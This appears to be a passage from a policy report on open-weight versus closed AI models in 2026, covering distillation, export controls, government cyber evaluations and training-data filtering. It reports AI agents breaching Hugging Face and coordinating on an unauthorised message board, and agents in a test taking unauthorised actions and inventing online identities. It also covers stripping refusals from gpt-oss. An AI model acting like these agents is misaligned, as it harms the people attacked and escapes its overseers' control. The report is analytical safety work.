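Developers of closed models can act against distillation themselves. Altering earlier turns in a conversation is one way to extract a model's reasoning, and in October Anthropic limited users' ability to do this. It also began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic reported that the reasoning text available for copying fell by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other developers and the cloud companies did the same. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms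 Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers in November as under pressure from both sides.

### China's draft controls

Beijing may also reduce the supply of open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. So Alibaba could probably keep selling access to a closed Qwen model from servers in China, but might need a licence to install it in a data centre in Singapore.

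Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, including K3 and everything before it. This exemption reflects the same practical limit as American law. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

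How much this matters depends on how officials use the simplified licence. If they approve releases within days, little will change. If they hold back a model that is good at hacking, China will have a form of the pre-release review that the United States exempted open weights from. Uren predicted in July that Beijing would grow uneasy about powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Officials could also withhold a model to put pressure on Washington, and American hosts that had built a business on the next Kimi or Qwen would have no say in the decision.

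### Who would pay for a ban?

The economic argument for restrictions is that open weights discourage companies from paying for frontier models, which is why Ball has called them "inherently decelerationist." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $5 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month from it until a free model catches up. With an eight-month lead it makes $3 billion, but with a four-month lead it loses $1 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind. If distillation shortens the lead, the money companies spend on frontier models also helps their competitors improve.

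Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends preserving a mix of open and closed models. US businesses still spend about 96 per cent of their model budgets on closed models, which supports the reply so far. The example assumes that a leader loses all its income as soon as a free rival catches up, and that doesn't happen. But the rival may still force prices down, and Ball worries about investment in future models, which last year's spending can't measure.

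The security argument is strongest when the government is the customer. An agency has good reason to keep a rival state's model out of a weapons system, whatever the model costs, so bans on government purchases are the easiest of the proposals to defend. Extending them to commercial users is harder to justify, because a company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no data to China.

Opponents of a wider ban say it would hurt Americans. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models while American researchers lost access, and that a ban could disrupt safety talks with Beijing. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times also predicted that restrictions would backfire (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Restricting American open models would also help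 Chinese ones, as Meta warned in 2024 about foreign models in general. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on an open one.

These objections are strong against a ban on use, but they hardly apply to the chip rules, which don't stop anyone from using existing models. The chip rules do have a drawback that takes longer to appear. If Moonshot releases models half as often, American businesses will also wait longer for cheap ones, unless Meta, Nvidia or Reflection fills the gap.

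Tech Policy Press takes a position between the two camps. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The US government could impose that duty directly on Meta or Nvidia, but it could regulate Moonshot mainly through the American companies that host K3. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would therefore probably do much of the testing of Chinese models.

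## How well do the companies' safety arguments hold up?

Companies that publish weights make four main safety arguments: openness lets more people find and fix a model's faults, defenders need models they can run themselves, closed models fail too, and another open release adds little danger to what is already available. The argument about defenders has the strongest evidence. The argument about added danger held for most releases up to 2025, but it gets weaker as open models get better at hacking.

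### Finding faults and fixing them

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. After the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

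Outsiders who want to test an unreleased closed model need the developer's cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would not get access to new models from either company. AISI had tested two newer OpenAI models by December, but a developer that grants early access can also refuse it. Some safety research needs the weights themselves, including part of AISI's own work, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

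Fixing a fault is harder than finding one. Open-source software gets safer because the people who run it want the patches and install them. Some faults in AI models can be fixed in a similar way. In 2025 NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models often obeyed malicious instructions planted by attackers. A year later, none of the public attacks of this kind that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Businesses have good reason to switch to a model that resists these attacks.

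Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to switch to a safer one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. Z.ai can train its next model to refuse such tasks, but people can keep using GLM-5.2. Openness therefore helps much less with faults that let users harm others than with faults that harm the users themselves.

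This argument supports giving official testers guaranteed access to closed models, which would provide some of the same scrutiny as publishing the weights. It doesn't support restricting open weights or exempting them from testing.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence that defenders need their own models comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were AI agents running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board.

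Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the long log of the agents' actions with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

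Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. The advice is sensible, even though Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Relaxing the filters for verified defenders would have prevented the refusals. But the victim would still have had to send its logs to another company, and a small firm attacked over a weekend might not already have been verified.

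GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it was months behind the best closed models. The case supports keeping models of that standard available, but it doesn't show that defenders need every stronger model to be made public immediately. Attackers can download public weights on the same day as defenders. The main argument for releasing a powerful model in stages is that defenders who get it first have time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it.

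### Closed models fail too

Closed models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so keeping weights private does not make a model safe. In a smaller incident, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its filters against hacking misuse, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to help get it approved.

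Closed developers can also be hacked, so the safety of private weights depends on the security of the company that stores them. Researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

But people could stop these failures. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and in June Anthropic took Fable offline for everyone. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5 behaved the same way, its developer could not shut down copies that others had downloaded.

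The failures of closed models are a good reason to test them strictly, but they don't justify leaving open models out of testing, as the White House did in August. Testing both equally, as Amodei proposed in July, would fit this evidence better.

### How much does one more release add?

The idea of judging open weights by their marginal risk, as NTIA did in 2024, comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors came mainly from universities, but also included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Their framework takes one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

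1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse.
5. Consider how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The six could still be right about the danger, but none proved on its own that open models had increased it.

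Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the added risk from open models in two examples. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with no particular skill make such pictures of someone they knew, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. A rule on new releases would do little about models already in wide use, so they favour action against the images and against models specially tuned to make them.

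The low estimate for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less certain for the models of 2026.

The comparison also changes each time a developer releases a better model. If R₀ is the risk from the best model already available, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks after each new release, the added risks sum to the whole increase:

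(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose that on an invented scale, a score of 60 means a model could help a beginner cause mass casualties, and the best open model scores 40. Five releases that each add 4 points would reach 60, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Something like this is already happening. In November 2025, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had each in turn set a new high on at least some tests.

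Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. A regulator using it would also need a fixed limit, so that many small steps could not add up to a disaster.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, and it kept its general abilities while refusals fell to nearly zero. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for hacking, on 264 practice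 challenges.

The researchers mainly compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. Neither model could break through any of the simulated networks without hints.

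OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was judging its own product, as Meta's board is supposed to do for Meta's models, but it published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the work. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly little training material and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

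They also warned developers to consider a model's total danger as well as its marginal risk, because a series of small advances could eventually make open models highly dangerous.

The study offers a better test for open weights than counting refusals. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how often models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index tests open models without an outside filter, which is realistic and useful to a business choosing a model. But it tests them as released, and a serious attacker would modify them first.

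If a developer tries hard to make its model harmful and the model still stays well below a danger level, regulators have little reason to restrict it further. This supports having no special rule for gpt-oss beyond the test itself.

### What the governments measured

Both governments have since tested stronger open models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. It also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI tested hacking, mathematics, science and software engineering. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports its finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

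| Open-weight model | Tester | Subject | Approximate lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |

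In its 2025 tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap has since narrowed. The two agencies closely agree about GLM-5.2, though they sometimes work together and are not fully independent. Open models were also cheaper to use. One attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These lags may understate how much an open release helps an attacker. CAISI measured the abilities of the newest closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but an ordinary customer would have to get around those safeguards. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use all of the model's abilities. AISI said that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models.

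The two agencies then tested Kimi K3 together while it was still available only as a service. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to TechInformed, four closed models had completed it in earlier tests. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The test network also has no defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the agencies concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

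On another test, K3 had 41 chances to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full takeover and never succeeded. The best closed models succeeded 20 times on average.

K3 added little risk beyond that of the best closed models, but more beyond that of earlier open models. It was clearly better than any earlier open model at attacking a network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, supports the comparison with open models. At the end of 2025, every model with public results scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models solved their first tasks on the test early in 2026, and K3 did so a few months later.

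Closed models have since moved ahead again. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest range AISI has built. If the lag stays what it was in the summer, an open model might do the same by mid-2027. It may take longer because Chinese developers now have fewer chips, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

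### Can a safeguard survive release?

Because people with the weights can undo refusal training, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this approach. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. The best methods for making a trained model forget information failed after several hundred steps of training meant to undo them.

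Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

Stricter filtering has worked in specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins made them worse at viral proteins but not at others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject while a language model was learning everything else, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way then needed more than 20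 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) challenges the earlier results. The researchers changed the mathematical form of an unfiltered model's weights and, with little compute, reproduced the resistance that *Deep Ignorance* had credited to filtering. The filtered model may therefore have resisted retraining partly because of how its weights responded to training, and not only because it lacked the knowledge. If so, filtering may offer much less protection than the tenfold figure suggests.

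*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but points out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it through a search tool or a document. Most of the experiments also used small models, and Kimi K3 is more than 900 times as large as the largest of the protein models.

For now, a regulator could reasonably ask developers to filter out a narrow subject such as enhancing viruses, but should not accept filtering as proof that a model is safe. Filtering is less suited to hacking, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as breaking into it.

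### Testing before the weights are public

Moonshot unintentionally showed how a staged release could work. It published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and the British and American agencies released their joint assessment in between. The agencies had little time, could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and had no power to delay the release. Meta left about ten weeks between launching Muse Spark 1.2 and publishing its weights, which would be enough for a much fuller examination.

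A rule could require this order only for models that do better on dangerous tasks than any open model already available, or that come close to a fixed danger level. During the closed stage, the developer or an official tester would try to make the model harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers of weaker models could publish immediately. If regulators held back a safe model, its users would wait a few more months, but regulators could never reverse the release of a dangerous one.

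The fixed limit would cause a problem if a foreign developer had already published an equally dangerous model. Holding back an American model would then protect hardly anyone, and it would deny defenders a version they might trust more. Regulators could reasonably let the American developer publish, but they would be accepting a level of danger they had meant to prevent.

The right response to a failed test depends on the danger. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, so keeping a model that is good at hacking closed for a few months, while defenders use it, could prevent real harm. But the delay helps only if defenders use the time, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists staged deployment as an unsolved problem. A delay would help much less with biology, where, as Amodei pointed out, a defence can take years. For biological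 weapons, it makes more sense to withhold the capability through filtering, but this happens during the main training, so a developer that waits for a failed test may have to retrain the model from scratch.
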